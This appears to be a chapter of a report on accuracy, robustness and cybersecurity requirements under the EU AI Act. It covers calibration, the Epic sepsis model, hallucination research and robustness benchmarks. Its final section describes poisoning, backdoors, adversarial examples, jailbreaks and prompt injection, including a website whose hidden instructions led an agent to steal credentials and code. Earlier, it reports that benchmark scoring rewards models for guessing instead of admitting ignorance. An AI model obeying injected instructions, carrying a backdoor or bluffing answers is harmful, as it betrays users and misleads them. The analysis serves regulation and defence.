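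In practice, a company would add melanomas from hospital archives to its test set. This is a reasonable way to measure recall if the archive cases resemble those in the clinic, but it distorts any metric that depends on the base rate. If half the test cases were melanomas, the sensitive system's precision would be 90% instead of 2%.

The method of calculating the interval can also make the product look better than the test supports. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues name *bootstrapping* as the most common approach in machine learning. The developer draws many new test sets at random from the existing one, with repeats, and sees how much the result varies. For a recall of 19 out of 20, this gives roughly 85% to 100%, because every new set is drawn from the same 20 cases, which include only one miss. A company that reports the bootstrap interval appears to have ruled out a recall of 80%, but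 the interval from the exact method includes 80%.

### What level to accept

A human doing the same job is a natural benchmark for how well a system should perform, but this leaves open whether the system should match, for example, the average dermatologist or the best one, and whether it must do so on every metric. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues argue that the answer depends on the system's role. If it replaces a dermatologist's yearly check of high-risk patients, it should do better than the dermatologist. If it only supports general practitioners, who would otherwise rely on their own eyes, a lower level may be enough. A system for a new procedure has no such benchmark, so the provider has to judge the possible harm directly.

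After all four choices, a requirement for the skin-cancer system might read as follows, with invented figures:

> The system shall flag at least 90% of melanomas and clear at least 85% of benign moles in photographs of adults' moles taken in a clinic with the specified camera. The lower limit of the 95% confidence interval for each rate shall meet that rate's minimum. The test set shall include at least 200 biopsy-confirmed melanomas and no patients from the training data. The provider shall report recall and its confidence interval for each skin type.

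The sensitive system fails this requirement when it detects 19 of 20 melanomas but would pass if it detected 190 of 200, although its recall is 95% in both cases. Both the sensitive system, on the first test, and the always-benign system would have met a requirement of only "at least 90% accurate".

European standards will probably set out how providers should make these choices without prescribing the outcomes. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expect the accuracy standard to concentrate on procedure, because standards committees usually avoid hard value questions and experts disagree on acceptable error rates. The abstract of the draft, prEN 18229-4, fits that expectation, as it lists terminology, concepts, requirements and guidance that are not specific to any sector. Older papers and AESIA's guide call the accuracy draft prEN 18229-2, but that number now belongs to a draft on transparency,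 as Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026) shows. A more specialised draft on evaluating computer vision systems, prEN 18281, was open for public comment from April to June 2026, according to DIN (2026).

### Calibration

The metrics so far describe a system's errors in general. A doctor examining a mole wants to know how likely the system is to be wrong about that mole, which is the indication the expert group asked for. This estimate is useful only if the system is *calibrated*, meaning that its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Among all moles that a calibrated system gives a 10% risk of melanoma, about 10% are melanomas.

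To check calibration, testers group outputs with similar stated risks and compare the stated risk in each group with the share of cases that are melanomas. A calibration plot graphs this comparison, and a perfectly calibrated system follows the diagonal. The *expected calibration error* is the average gap between stated and actual risk, weighted by group size.

Expected calibration error can also be misleading when a condition is rare. Suppose the system gives 9,000 moles a melanoma risk of 0.1%, and 9 of them are melanomas. It gives another 1,000 a risk of 10%, and 11 of them are melanomas. The predicted risk matches the actual rate in the large group, but in the small group the actual rate is 1.1%, a gap of 8.9 percentage points. The expected calibration error is 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 8.9, or about 0.9 points, which looks excellent even though every patient in the small group, where the predictions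 matter most, was given a risk about nine times too high.

Calibration and AUROC measure different things. A system that gives every one of these 10,000 moles a 0.2% risk is perfectly calibrated for them but can't tell any two apart. Halving every score from a calibrated system leaves the ranking and the AUROC unchanged but makes the system miscalibrated. A provider that declares only an AUROC has therefore not shown that anyone can read its scores as probabilities.

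*Conformal prediction* expresses uncertainty as a set of answers instead of a percentage. The developer uses past cases to set how large the sets must be to include the right answer, for example, 95% of the time. For a difficult mole, the output would be "benign or melanoma", so the doctor would at least know to examine it herself. The guarantee holds on average and only while new cases resemble the past ones.

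### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs start to fail, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, a US electronic health records company, released a model that scores hospital patients' risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 in its information sheet.

Researchers at the University of Michigan then tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays from 2018 and 2019 and published the results in 2021 as *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. The AUROC was 0.63, and calibration was poor. At the alert threshold they examined, the model missed 1,709 of 2,552 patients with sepsis (67%) and raised alerts for 18% of all patients. About 12% of those alerts were correct. The published counts imply an accuracy of about 80%, compared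 with 93% for a model that never raised an alert.

Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reported that Epic disputed the study. Much of the gap came from how sepsis was defined. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reported that Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. The researchers used a clinical definition and removed scores from after treatment had started. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but that its definition was not the one that matters to patients. A model that mostly flags sepsis after doctors have already recognised it can have a good AUROC but give them very little help.

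That finding describes the first version of the model. In 2022, Epic released a second version, a different type of model that hospitals can tune to their own past patients. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2026), Wong, Currey and colleagues tested it on 227,091 patient visits at four US health systems, all of which had tuned it. AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, which was higher than the old version's at every site and in line with Epic's figures of 0.83 to 0.86. By Epic's count, more than 100 organisations were still using the old version in August 2025, while 95 were using the new one.

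The new version still raises many false alarms. Wong and colleagues set the threshold at each site so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases, and between 13% and 26% of alerts were correct. The site with the best AUROC, 0.92, had a precision of 20%, while a site with an AUROC of 0.85 reached 26% because sepsis was more than three times as common there. The thresholds ranged from 14 to 37 on the model's 100-point scale, so using the same threshold everywhere would have caught different shares of sepsis cases at different hospitals.

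Measured accuracy also depends heavily on what the evaluator counts. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) evaluated the same sepsis model on the same 31,951 stays at three hospitals near Boston in two ways. Judging each stay by its highest score, the usual method, gave an AUROC of 0.86, and 14.5% of alerts were correct. Judging the scores hour by hour, by whether sepsis followed within eight hours, gave an AUROC of 0.62, and about 4% of alerts were correct, or 24 false alerts for every true one.

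Tuttle and colleagues explain that the usual method takes the highest score in the eight hours before onset for patients with sepsis, which discards their earlier false alarms. It also looks for false alarms over the whole stay in patients without sepsis, who tend to go home sooner and so have fewer chances to trigger one. The hourly method is also imperfect because its result depends on the time window. In addition, these hospitals used the version of the model without local tuning. Wong and colleagues also tried scoring each prediction separately, with a 12-hour window, and found a much smaller drop, to between 0.75 and 0.85. The figure of 0.62 therefore doesn't show how the model performs everywhere. But a hospital that reads "AUROC 0.86" in a brochure should ask which method produced it, because its nurses will receive the alerts one at a time.

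### When there is no single right answer

Accuracy is harder to define for an AI system that generates text than for one that classifies images. A biopsy can usually show whether a mole is a melanoma, but a language model writing a letter to the patient's doctor has thousands of acceptable outputs, so evaluators have to decide what counts as correct. They can run tests on computer code, compare the final answer to a mathematics problem with a known one, and break a letter into separate claims to check each against the records.

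The measured accuracy of clinical letters written by a language model depends heavily on whether evaluators count correct claims or error-free letters. If a letter makes 20 claims and one is false, 95% of its claims are correct, but the letter still contains an error. Neither measure distinguishes a minor error, such as a misspelt street name, from a serious one, such as the wrong side of the body. A letter that says almost nothing can also score perfectly, so evaluators need to measure completeness too, much as recall complements precision. Many evaluators use another language model to grade the letters, which introduces that model's own errors.

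*Hallucinations* are plausible but false statements that language models produce. Some contradict the material in the user's request, as when a letter reports a biopsy that is not in the notes the user supplied. Others contradict facts about the world. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked a leading open model for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong.

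Their explanation has two parts. The first concerns initial training, in which a model learns to imitate a huge collection of text. Kalai and colleagues compare writing correct statements with the easier task of labelling statements as valid or invalid. They prove that if a model is well calibrated and there are many more ways to be wrong than right, its rate of false statements is at least roughly twice its error rate on the labelling task. Birthdays follow no pattern, so nobody can label an unfamiliar one reliably. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, then by their theory the model will get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no errors.

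The second part explains why later training, which is partly meant to remove such errors, leaves many in place. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model knows 70 answers out of 100 and has a 20% chance of guessing each of the others correctly, it scores 70 by admitting ignorance. If it guesses instead, it averages a score of 76 and 24 false statements. Kalai and colleagues checked ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave partial credit, but its scoring guide might still rank "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains a hallucination.

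They propose stating a confidence target, t, in each question. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1−t) points. If a model has probability p of being right, answering earns an average of p − (1−p) × t/(1−t) points, which is above zero only if p is greater than t. The penalty for a wrong answer is 1 point at t = 0.5, 3 at 0.75, and 9 at 0.9. (The paper gives the middle penalty as 2, apparently by mistake.) With a target of 0.75, the guessing model above would fall from 76 points to 4, while the honest one would keep its 70. Testers could then raise t and check whether the model answers fewer questions and makes fewer errors.

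Better scoring may not be enough. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) adds that people who rate answers during training often prefer confident, fluent ones, so a model can earn rewards for sounding sure. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) describes a more pessimistic theory, based on a 2024 proof that no language model can match the truth on every possible question. If that theory is right, developers can manage and disclose errors but never eliminate them. However, the proof does not rule out avoiding false statements, because a model can decline to answer. The same paper cites evidence that larger models hold usable signals of their own uncertainty, at least on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions.

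Those signals do not reliably reach the user. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) reports that models used a hedge such as "probably" in 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones. Hedging was barely better than chance at distinguishing wrong answers from right ones (AUROC 0.56), and 40% of answers without a hedge were wrong. Of 471 answers to questions that lacked necessary context, only 27 pointed out the gap or stated an assumption.

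### Is accuracy a purely technical property?

There is a good case that measuring accuracy is a purely technical task. Once someone has fixed the metric, the test set and the definition of a correct answer, two competent engineers will get the same number whatever their values. For example, if a system finds 19 of the 20 melanomas in a test set, the engineers' ethical views don't change that count.

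Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues don't deny this, but they argue that values also enter before the threshold that worries critics of Article 15. They call all four choices "techno-normative" because each combines a technical step with a judgement about which harms matter. Epic's first model supports their argument. Epic and the Michigan researchers could both calculate its AUROC correctly and still get results more than 0.1 apart, because they disagreed about when a prediction has to arrive to be useful.

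A defender of the technical view can reply that the provider should state how bad it considers each type of error, and the rest is arithmetic. If a system's risk scores are calibrated, the best policy for a given U is to flag every mole whose risk is above 1/(1+U). With U = 110, the threshold is 0.9%. The same formula can be used to calculate U from a threshold. A company that sets its threshold at 5% is acting as if a missed melanoma were only 19 times as bad as a false alarm, whether or not anyone there has discussed it. Outsiders can calculate that figure and ask the company to defend it. Kalai and colleagues rely on the same idea when they put the penalty in the question. They accept that their values of t are somewhat arbitrary, but argue that a stated target still allows objective grading.

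Some people reject U altogether because it puts a death from melanoma and the burden of needless appointments on a single scale, which Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues note is ethically controversial. But every threshold implies a value for U, so leaving it out does not avoid the comparison. A more practical weakness is that a single number gives every missed melanoma the same weight, although a doctor may catch one at the next visit and have no second chance to catch another. It also does not show who bears the errors, since two systems can have the same weighted total of errors while one of them misses cancers mainly in patients with dark skin.

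Stating how bad each type of error is judged to be therefore lets other people check the choice, though it doesn't make the choice a technical one. A provider could publish U together with the four counts for each skin type. A hospital that considers a missed melanoma 300 times as bad as a false alarm could then use that figure and see whether it would still buy the same system.

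## Robustness to changed conditions

A declared recall or precision describes how a system performed under its test conditions. Robustness in the narrow sense is how well that performance holds when those conditions change. Measuring it requires first deciding which changes matter.

### A relation with four parts

Freiesleben and Grote (2023), in *Beyond generalization*, argue that the bare word "robust" leaves out most of what a tester needs to know. They define robustness as a relation with four parts:

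- the *target* is what must stay stable, such as recall;
- the *modifier* is what changes, such as the photographs;
- the *domain* is the range of changes that the target must withstand in its setting, such as the cameras and lighting found in clinics;
- the *tolerance* is the loss that is still acceptable.

Their formula limits change in either direction. For a performance measure only losses matter, so a tester can write:

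baseline performance − worst performance over the listed changes ≤ tolerance

In symbols, this is P₀ − min P(m) ≤ α, where the minimum covers every change m in the domain.

Suppose the skin-cancer system has a recall of 0.92 in normal testing, 0.88 on blurred photographs and 0.79 with a new camera, and the company tolerates a drop of up to 0.05. Blur lowers recall by 0.04, which is within the limit, but the new camera lowers it by 0.13. Because the worst result counts, the system is not robust over this list of conditions, though it would pass if the company removed the new camera from the list.

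A low baseline makes the test easy to pass. The system that always answers "benign" has a recall of 0 under all conditions, so its recall never drops and it passes at any tolerance. A robustness requirement therefore needs a minimum level of performance as well as a tolerance. The sample requirement for the skin-cancer system set minimum recall at 90%, so a recall of 88% would breach it even though the loss is within tolerance.

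The measured loss also depends on chance. If the company blurs photographs of 200 melanomas and sensitivity falls from 0.92 to 0.88, the system detects 176 of them instead of 184. Even if blur only ever turned detections into misses, the 95% confidence interval for the loss would run from about 0.01 to 0.07. The measured loss would be below 0.05, but the true loss could still be above it. The interval would be about twice as wide if the company used one set of 200 melanomas for the unblurred photographs and a separate set of 200 for the blurred ones.

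### Three families of test

ISO/IEC 24029 is a series of documents on testing the robustness of neural networks. Part 1, an overview (ISO/IEC, 2021), defines robustness as maintaining performance "under any circumstances", which no system could do. But it also tells testers to start with specific goals, and rejects the goal "robust to inputs dissimilar to those on which it has been trained" as too vague. Testers then plan and run the tests, interpret the results and decide whether the system has met the goals. If it hasn't, they return to an earlier step, where they may change the metrics.

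**Statistical tests** measure the same metric under normal and changed conditions. ISO/IEC's draft of Part 3, which covers these tests, is stricter. Like Article 9 of the AI Act, it requires testers to set their thresholds beforehand. It also requires them to test each change separately where possible, and then in meaningful combinations, because a blurred photograph from the new camera may be harder to handle than one with only the blur or only the camera change. These tests show how much performance drops on a particular dataset, but can't guarantee anything about photographs outside it. ISO/IEC lists the draft as still under development, with voting closed.

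In a **formal test**, the tester describes the network and the requirement mathematically, and a program looks for a proof that the requirement holds. The result can be a proof, a counterexample or no conclusion (ISO/IEC 2023, Part 2). For example, a proof might show that the system still flags a particular photograph of a melanoma after any rotation of up to 5 degrees, whereas a statistical test would cover only the angles tried.

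Such a proof is *local*, so it doesn't extend to the next patient's photograph. A *global* proof covers all valid inputs, but is more practical when each input has a clear meaning, as in aircraft collision avoidance, than when the inputs are pixels. Proofs also become difficult for large networks. They require a mathematical description of the change, which is easy to write for a rotation and much harder for a switch to a camera that hasn't been bought yet.

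**Empirical tests** rely on experiment, observation and expert judgement. CEN-CENELEC's *CEN/CLC ISO/IEC/TR 24029-1:2023*, the European edition of Part 1, lists field trials, testing after the fact and benchmarking. It is a technical report and gives no presumption of conformity. Freiesleben and Grote describe a field study in Thailand of a model that, during development, had matched certified ophthalmologists at diagnosing diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease. In the clinics, the model could not grade many images because of the lighting. A field trial can reveal a problem that nobody had listed in advance, but another team may not be able to reproduce the judgements made in it.

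### Faulty sensors and corrupted input

Some changes occur within the intended use, such as a dirty lens, power-line noise in a heart recording, or a damaged file. The draft Part 3 calls the ability to cope with these *in-domain* robustness. *Out-of-domain* robustness concerns inputs the provider did not design the system for. For a speech recogniser built for German as spoken in Germany, background voices are an in-domain test and Austrian German is an out-of-domain one. The provider can test on Austrian German without being obliged to support it, and the results show users what to expect if they try it.

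Testers can often make corrupted input from good input, which gives them pairs that differ only in the corruption. The corruption has to be realistic, because a system that tolerates random specks in an image may still fail when the camera lens has a fingerprint on it.

Components can also change. A company that moves its neural network to a cheaper chip may have to store the network's numbers with fewer digits, which can alter some outputs. The draft therefore recommends checking whether the system still meets its thresholds after such a move.

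Instead of scoring a bad photograph, a system can detect the problem and hand the case to a person. The test then measures detection, and the provider should report both how many bad photographs the system stops and how many good ones it rejects.

### Typing errors and rewording

Typing errors can degrade a language model's input, much as a dirty lens degrades a camera's. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) altered the questions in eight well-known benchmarks in ways meant to leave the right answers unchanged. Human and AI judges checked samples of the altered questions and found that 99.8% kept everything needed to answer. The table shows how many percentage points four of the eight models lost, averaged over six multiple-choice benchmarks. "Padding" means adding characters such as quotation marks or blank lines around the question.

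| Model | Typing and spacing errors | Padding | Added context | Rewording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen 32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

No model is the most robust to every type of alteration. Of the eight models, GPT-5's performance fell the least when text was padded and the most when it was reworded. Applying a single type of alteration changed the ranking of the six open models in 63% of cases, so a buyer who compares models on clean text may choose one that does worse on real messages.

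The figures probably overstate the typical loss, because each is the worst result in its group. They also come from single runs, so some of the loss may be variation between identical runs. Rewording may have had only a mild effect because another language model did it and tidied the questions. In a separate test on Claude Opus 4.5, letting the model reason step by step reduced the loss from word-level errors only slightly, from 2.79 to 2.38 points.

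*Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* (2026) reports smaller losses for French text. Heavy alterations lowered the accuracy of six models by 0.63 to 1.79 points overall, and keyboard errors, the worst type, lowered it by 0.89 to 4.02 points. The larger models lost less accuracy than their smaller counterparts. But the probabilities that models attached to their answers got worse in all six, and the decline was not reliably smaller in the larger models. A provider that targeted only accuracy could therefore miss this decline, which matters to anyone who relies on those probabilities.

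*Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* (2026) argues, more optimistically, that robustness comes with competence at a task and that different alterations act as largely interchangeable noise. The second claim is hard to reconcile with the table, where Llama 3.1 8B loses more than 20 points from padding and none from rewording. The first claim may still hold for tasks that a model has fully mastered, because few of its answers are then borderline.

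### Long conversations

People rarely put everything they want into one message. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, took complete instructions and had a simulated user reveal them piece by piece. One was a sum about how long a boy needs to make 60 snowballs if some of them melt. The user first asked only how long it would be before he was ready, and gave the numbers later. Across 15 models, six tasks and more than 200,000 conversations, performance fell by 39% on average. (The paper's introduction gives averages of 90% and 65%, which imply a smaller relative drop of 28%.)

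Laban and colleagues also gave the models all the pieces at once as a list, to check that the splitting had not caused the problem. They attribute the problem to the models guessing missing details, offering a full solution too early and then relying on it.

*Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) attributes more of the performance loss to the exchange between user and model. The simulated users never corrected a model's wrong assumptions, though many real users would. Adding a component that rewrites the user's messages to clarify their intent recovered much of the loss. If this explanation is right, a provider could make its system more robust without changing the model.

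Newer models still have the problem, but its size varies greatly. In *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, Tack, Laban and Neville (2026) tested nine models on conversations in which the user adds details, changes details and switches tasks, doing each twice. Each conversation ends at a standard benchmark question, so they could grade the final response against the benchmark's answer. GPT 5.5's score on school mathematics fell from 99.0% to 80.5%. It scored 96.0% with only added details, 97.0% with only changed details and 87.5% with only task switches, so task switches accounted for most of the drop.

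On programming tasks, GPT 5.5's score fell only from 86% to 80%, a difference of three tasks out of 50. DeepSeek V3.2's score did not fall, and three other models dropped to zero. Tack and colleagues report that some of the failing agents used up their limit of 100 tool calls per turn, mostly searching the code rather than editing or running it. On database questions with task switches, reminding GPT 5.5 at every turn of exactly what the user currently wanted raised its score from 65% to 75%, still short of the 80% it reached when it got the question in one message.

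Losses can also build up over a single piece of work. *Regression Accumulation in Multi-Turn LLM Programming Conversations* (2026) tested six models over eight rounds of changing requirements on 542 programming tasks. In 40% to 73% of the tasks, depending on the model, some behaviour that had worked earlier broke, and later rounds rarely restored it. Looking up documents doesn't prevent such losses. In *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026), every lookup method gave worse answers in conversation than in response to a single question, and the strongest method declined the most.

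### One standard for every system?

Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Lost in Vagueness* that robustness is not a fixed property of a system, so the same system can be robust in one setting and fragile in another. They start with the target, because the right metric depends on which errors matter. The relevant changes then depend on the use, the data and the type of model, and the right test depends on those changes.

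Two systems for detecting disease seem alike, since both use image-recognition networks. One looks for kidney cancer in microscope slides. Its developers trained it on slides from an American collection, the Cancer Genome Atlas, and tested it on slides from Aachen. They tested it against six kinds of attack, each at three strengths, and measured its AUROC before and after the attacks, as well as the share of attacks that succeeded. The other system looks for tuberculosis in chest X-rays. Its developers trained it on images from a hospital in Shenzhen, China, and compared its AUROC on other images from that hospital with its AUROC on American images.

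Testers chose very different tests in these cases, but each system may have needed other tests too. A kidney-cancer system may also receive slides from an unfamiliar laboratory, and someone might tamper with a chest X-ray. The X-ray comparison also changes the labels as well as the country. The Chinese set contains confirmed tuberculosis, while the American set contains features associated with it, so a fall in AUROC could come from the patients or from the labels.

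There are still good reasons to want one general standard. According to Tamponi and colleagues, the Commission's Joint Research Centre favours a small number of requirements for all sectors, with special rules only where strictly necessary. Fewer documents are easier to maintain, and common tests let buyers compare products. Even similar tests are hard to compare when each research team writes its own code to simulate typing errors. *perturber* (2026) partly addresses this with a catalogue of 68 text alterations, each with a fixed definition, so two teams that apply the same alteration make the same change.

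A provider cannot tell from shared definitions which changes matter. *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) found that five models all did worse when instructions arrived in pieces, but the size of the drop depended on the combination of task and model. The drop was large for database tasks, very small for summaries, and varied by model for code and mathematics, so a single robustness score for a language model would hide these differences.

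Tamponi and colleagues propose three layers of guidance. A general standard would set the terms and principles, standards for each field would list the likely changes and suitable tests, and a shared collection of good practice would keep both up to date. Providers could suggest new methods for the collection, but someone independent would have to review them, since a provider has a reason to propose tests its own product passes.

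The four-part definition suggests how requirements could be divided between the layers. A general standard can require a baseline, a tolerance set in advance and a measurement of the loss under the worst listed change for any system. The list of changes and the size of the tolerance must depend on what the system is used for. But the general standard could also require providers to justify leaving any foreseeable change off the list, so that the skin-cancer company couldn't omit the new camera without giving a reason.

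### Distribution shift

The X-ray test and the new camera are both examples of *distribution shift*, a difference between the data a system was trained and tested on and the data it receives in use. Such shifts often expose a *shortcut*, a pattern that predicts the answer in the training data for the wrong reason. Hornischer (2026), in *Robustness and trustworthiness in AI*, gives the example of a model that has learned to treat grass as a sign of a cow, which works until it is shown a cow somewhere else. Freiesleben and Grote describe a pneumonia model that used hooks at the edges of X-ray images. A test set from the same source as the training data contains the same hooks, so a model that relies on them still scores well in ordinary accuracy testing.

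Overall performance can also fall because the mix of cases changes, even if the system handles each case as well as before. Suppose recall is 95% for melanomas on light skin and 75% for those on dark skin. If the test melanomas are split evenly between the two, overall recall is 85%. In a clinic where 80% of the melanomas are on dark skin, it is 79%. This 6-point drop exceeds a tolerance of 0.05, although nothing about the system or the photographs has changed. The draft Part 3 counts such a change in mix as a robustness concern. Reporting recall for each skin type would let the clinic foresee the drop.

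In other cases the link between the input and the right answer changes. Freiesleben and Grote imagine a model trained on data from 2020 to predict COVID-19 from symptoms. By the end of 2022, a dry cough and a loss of smell had become less common signs of infection because the virus had mutated. Even if patients gave the same answers to the same questionnaire, the model's predictions would be less accurate.

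### Gradual drift after release

Many shifts are slow, as when clinics replace their cameras one by one or patients grow older. For systems that do not learn in use, the draft Part 3 requires regular tests on fresh, representative data against the thresholds used before release. It leaves the frequency to the risk assessment, with more frequent tests for high-risk uses.

Recall is hard to test because the test needs the true outcome, here the biopsy result. At the base rate used earlier, a clinic that photographs 1,000 moles a month sees about two melanomas, so it would need more than eight years to collect 200. A hundred such clinics together would collect them in a month, but pooling hides problems at individual clinics. If one clinic bought the new camera and recall there fell to 0.79, pooled recall would fall only from 0.92 to about 0.919.

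Late outcomes also make the early figures too high. Suppose 100 patients with melanoma visit clinics that use the new camera. The system flags 79, and biopsies confirm them within weeks. The other 21 patients go home reassured, and perhaps three of them come back soon with a visible problem. The company then knows of 82 melanomas, of which the system caught 79. Recall appears to be 96%, which is higher than at launch, but the true figure is 79%.

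A provider can look for drift without waiting for biopsies by comparing the brightness, colours or risk scores of new photographs with those from the original test. This would probably reveal the new camera within days, but not whether the change does any harm. It would also miss a change like the one in COVID-19 symptoms if the inputs looked the same. The provider can also rotate or slightly blur each new photograph and check whether the answer changes. This doesn't require biopsy results either, but an answer can be stable and wrong. The model's confidence is a doubtful substitute, because stated probabilities became less reliable on the altered French text.

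### Feedback loops

A system can also cause the shift itself. Freiesleben and Grote describe a hospital that uses a model to decide which COVID-19 patients to treat first. People who distrust algorithms may go elsewhere, which leaves the model with different patients from those it was trained on. In another of their examples, a model that predicts loan defaults is fair at first, but after a few months better-off applicants have learned how to get a good score, and marginalised groups pay higher interest.

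In both examples the model could remain unchanged after release. Article 15's duty on feedback loops covers only systems that continue to learn, so the provider of a model that does not change would have to address the problem under the general duty of consistent performance throughout the lifecycle.

The usual response to this kind of shift is to retrain the model on recent data, but the retrained model also influences people. Freiesleben and Grote note that a stable point can exist where the model performs well and its predictions cause no further shift, but only under very demanding conditions.

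The draft Part 3 requires systems that keep learning to be tested on both old and new data. These tests can show that a system has adapted to the new camera but become less accurate on images from the old one. They don't detect the feedback loop that arises when doctors biopsy only the moles the system flags, because the cancers it misses are then absent from both the new training data and the new test data.

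To break that loop, dermatologists would have to examine some moles that the system had cleared. With a recall of 0.92, a specificity of 90% and 20 melanomas in every 10,000 moles, random checks would find one missed melanoma for about every 5,600 cleared moles examined. The company could find more missed melanomas for the same effort by checking mainly moles that scored just below the threshold, but it would still need some random checks to find the melanomas that the system scores far below it.

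## Resilience to attack

A smeared lens can make the skin-cancer system miss a melanoma by accident, whereas an attacker chooses an input, or tampers with the system, to make it fail. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) therefore separates "adversarial robustness", which concerns deliberate attempts to cause wrong behaviour, from robustness to naturally occurring changes such as blur or worn sensors. A system can do well on one and badly on the other, because an attacker looks for failures that an average score doesn't reveal.

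### Why the worst case counts

Suppose a system that detects melanoma in photographs has a recall of 0.92, and there are 1,000 ways to alter each photograph slightly. For each melanoma the system detects, exactly one alteration makes it answer "benign", and that alteration varies between photographs. Random alterations would lower recall only to about 0.919, but an attacker who finds the right one for each photograph would lower it to zero.

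The tolerance test for changed conditions would miss this weakness. It takes the worst listed change, but it applies each change to all the photographs. If the failures are spread evenly over the 1,000 alterations, no single one lowers recall by more than about 0.001. A test of resilience has to take the worst case separately for each photograph:

recall under attack = melanomas detected under every permitted alteration / all melanomas

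Testers cannot try every possible alteration to a photograph, so they search for harmful ones. A better search might find harmful alterations that theirs missed. The measured recall is therefore an upper limit on the system's recall under attack for the test photographs, and the true figure may be much lower.

Attackers can also try repeatedly. If each independent attempt has a 1% chance of success, an attacker has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts and a 99% chance in 500. Blocking 99% of attacks is therefore weak protection unless something limits the number of attempts.

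### What attackers target

Article 15 lists the main kinds of attack without defining them in detail. CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282*, the draft European standard for the cybersecurity part of the article, defines them, in several cases more broadly than the wording of the Act.

In the Act, **data poisoning** means manipulating the training data. CEN-CENELEC also counts manipulating data that a system looks up while running. If the skin-cancer system drew its advice to doctors from a database of clinical guidance, someone could corrupt that advice by editing the database, without touching the training photographs.

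In the Act, **model poisoning** refers to attacks on ready-made components. The draft also includes attacks on the model's parameters, architecture and training process. Model poisoning can create a *backdoor*, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains the attacker's chosen trigger. The model responds normally to photographs without the trigger, so the ordinary accuracy test may miss the backdoor.

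CEN-CENELEC's draft defines **adversarial examples** more narrowly than the Act does. The Act covers any input designed to cause a mistake, while the draft requires a small change to a typical input. A large ink mark next to the mole would be an adversarial example only under the Act, but the draft has a broader term, "model evasion", that would include it.

In a **confidentiality attack**, the attacker uses the system's answers, without changing them, to work out whether a particular person's photograph was in the training data, to reconstruct some of that data, or to copy the model. For the skin-cancer company, identifying a person's photograph in the training data could reveal that they had been a patient at a cancer clinic.

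**Model flaws** differ from the other four items on the list because they are weaknesses an attacker uses rather than types of attack. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, criticise the term as vague. CEN-CENELEC now defines a model flaw as a weakness in a model's design, architecture, configuration or implementation that someone exploits, and adds that flaws exist independently of any attack. The category is very wide, since most successful attacks exploit some such weakness.

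The Act does not mention **prompt injection**, which mainly affects systems built on language models. Such a model receives both its instructions and the material it works on as text, and may treat a sentence in the material as an instruction. In the draft's terms, the injection is *direct* if the attacker types the instruction into the system and *indirect* if the attacker hides it in a document or web page that the system will read.

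Indirect injection is most dangerous for agents because they can act on what they read. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, describe how a website with hidden instructions led Google's Antigravity agent to steal a user's credentials and code. They argue that the list in Article 15 is poorly suited to agents because it concentrates on tampering with data, models or inputs at particular points, while someone who hijacks an agent may combine many steps that each look harmless.

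The list limits the duty less than this suggests, because the Act says that defences must "include" measures against the named attacks, and it states a general duty to resist interference before the list. CEN-CENELEC has also given threats to generative models their own clause. It is harder to determine who counts as an attacker. Article 15 refers to "unauthorised third parties", which fits the owner of a malicious website better than an authorised user, such as a doctor at the hospital, who persuades the system to ignore its own restrictions (a *jailbreak*). Gardhouse and colleagues read the duty as covering users as well as third parties, but the text is ambiguous.

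### What the draft standard asks of a provider

The draft's public enquiry in Germany ended on 15 July 2026, according to DIN (2026), and CEN-CENELEC has scheduled publication for January 2027. The draft leaves ordinary computer security, such as protecting the clinic's server, to existing standards.

A provider first identifies how and where the system will operate and which *assets* need protection. For the skin-cancer company, these might be the training photographs, the model's parameters and the score that triggers a warning. The provider then identifies the assets' weaknesses and the threats that could exploit them, decides which of the resulting risks matter, and selects measures to address those risks.

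For each of the five kinds of attack the Act lists, the draft arranges the measures by the five verbs in Article 15. The examples below show how the skin-cancer company might deal with poisoned training photographs.

| Duty | Purpose | Possible measure |
|---|---|---|
| Prevent | Keep the attack from succeeding | Accept photographs only from verified clinics |
| Detect | Notice an attack or an attempt | Compare each clinic's labels with its biopsy reports |
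| Respond | Act on the incident | Stop new uploads and postpone the next update |
| Resolve | Remove the cause | Delete the affected photographs and retrain the model |
| Control | Limit the consequences over time | Cap the share of training data from any one clinic |

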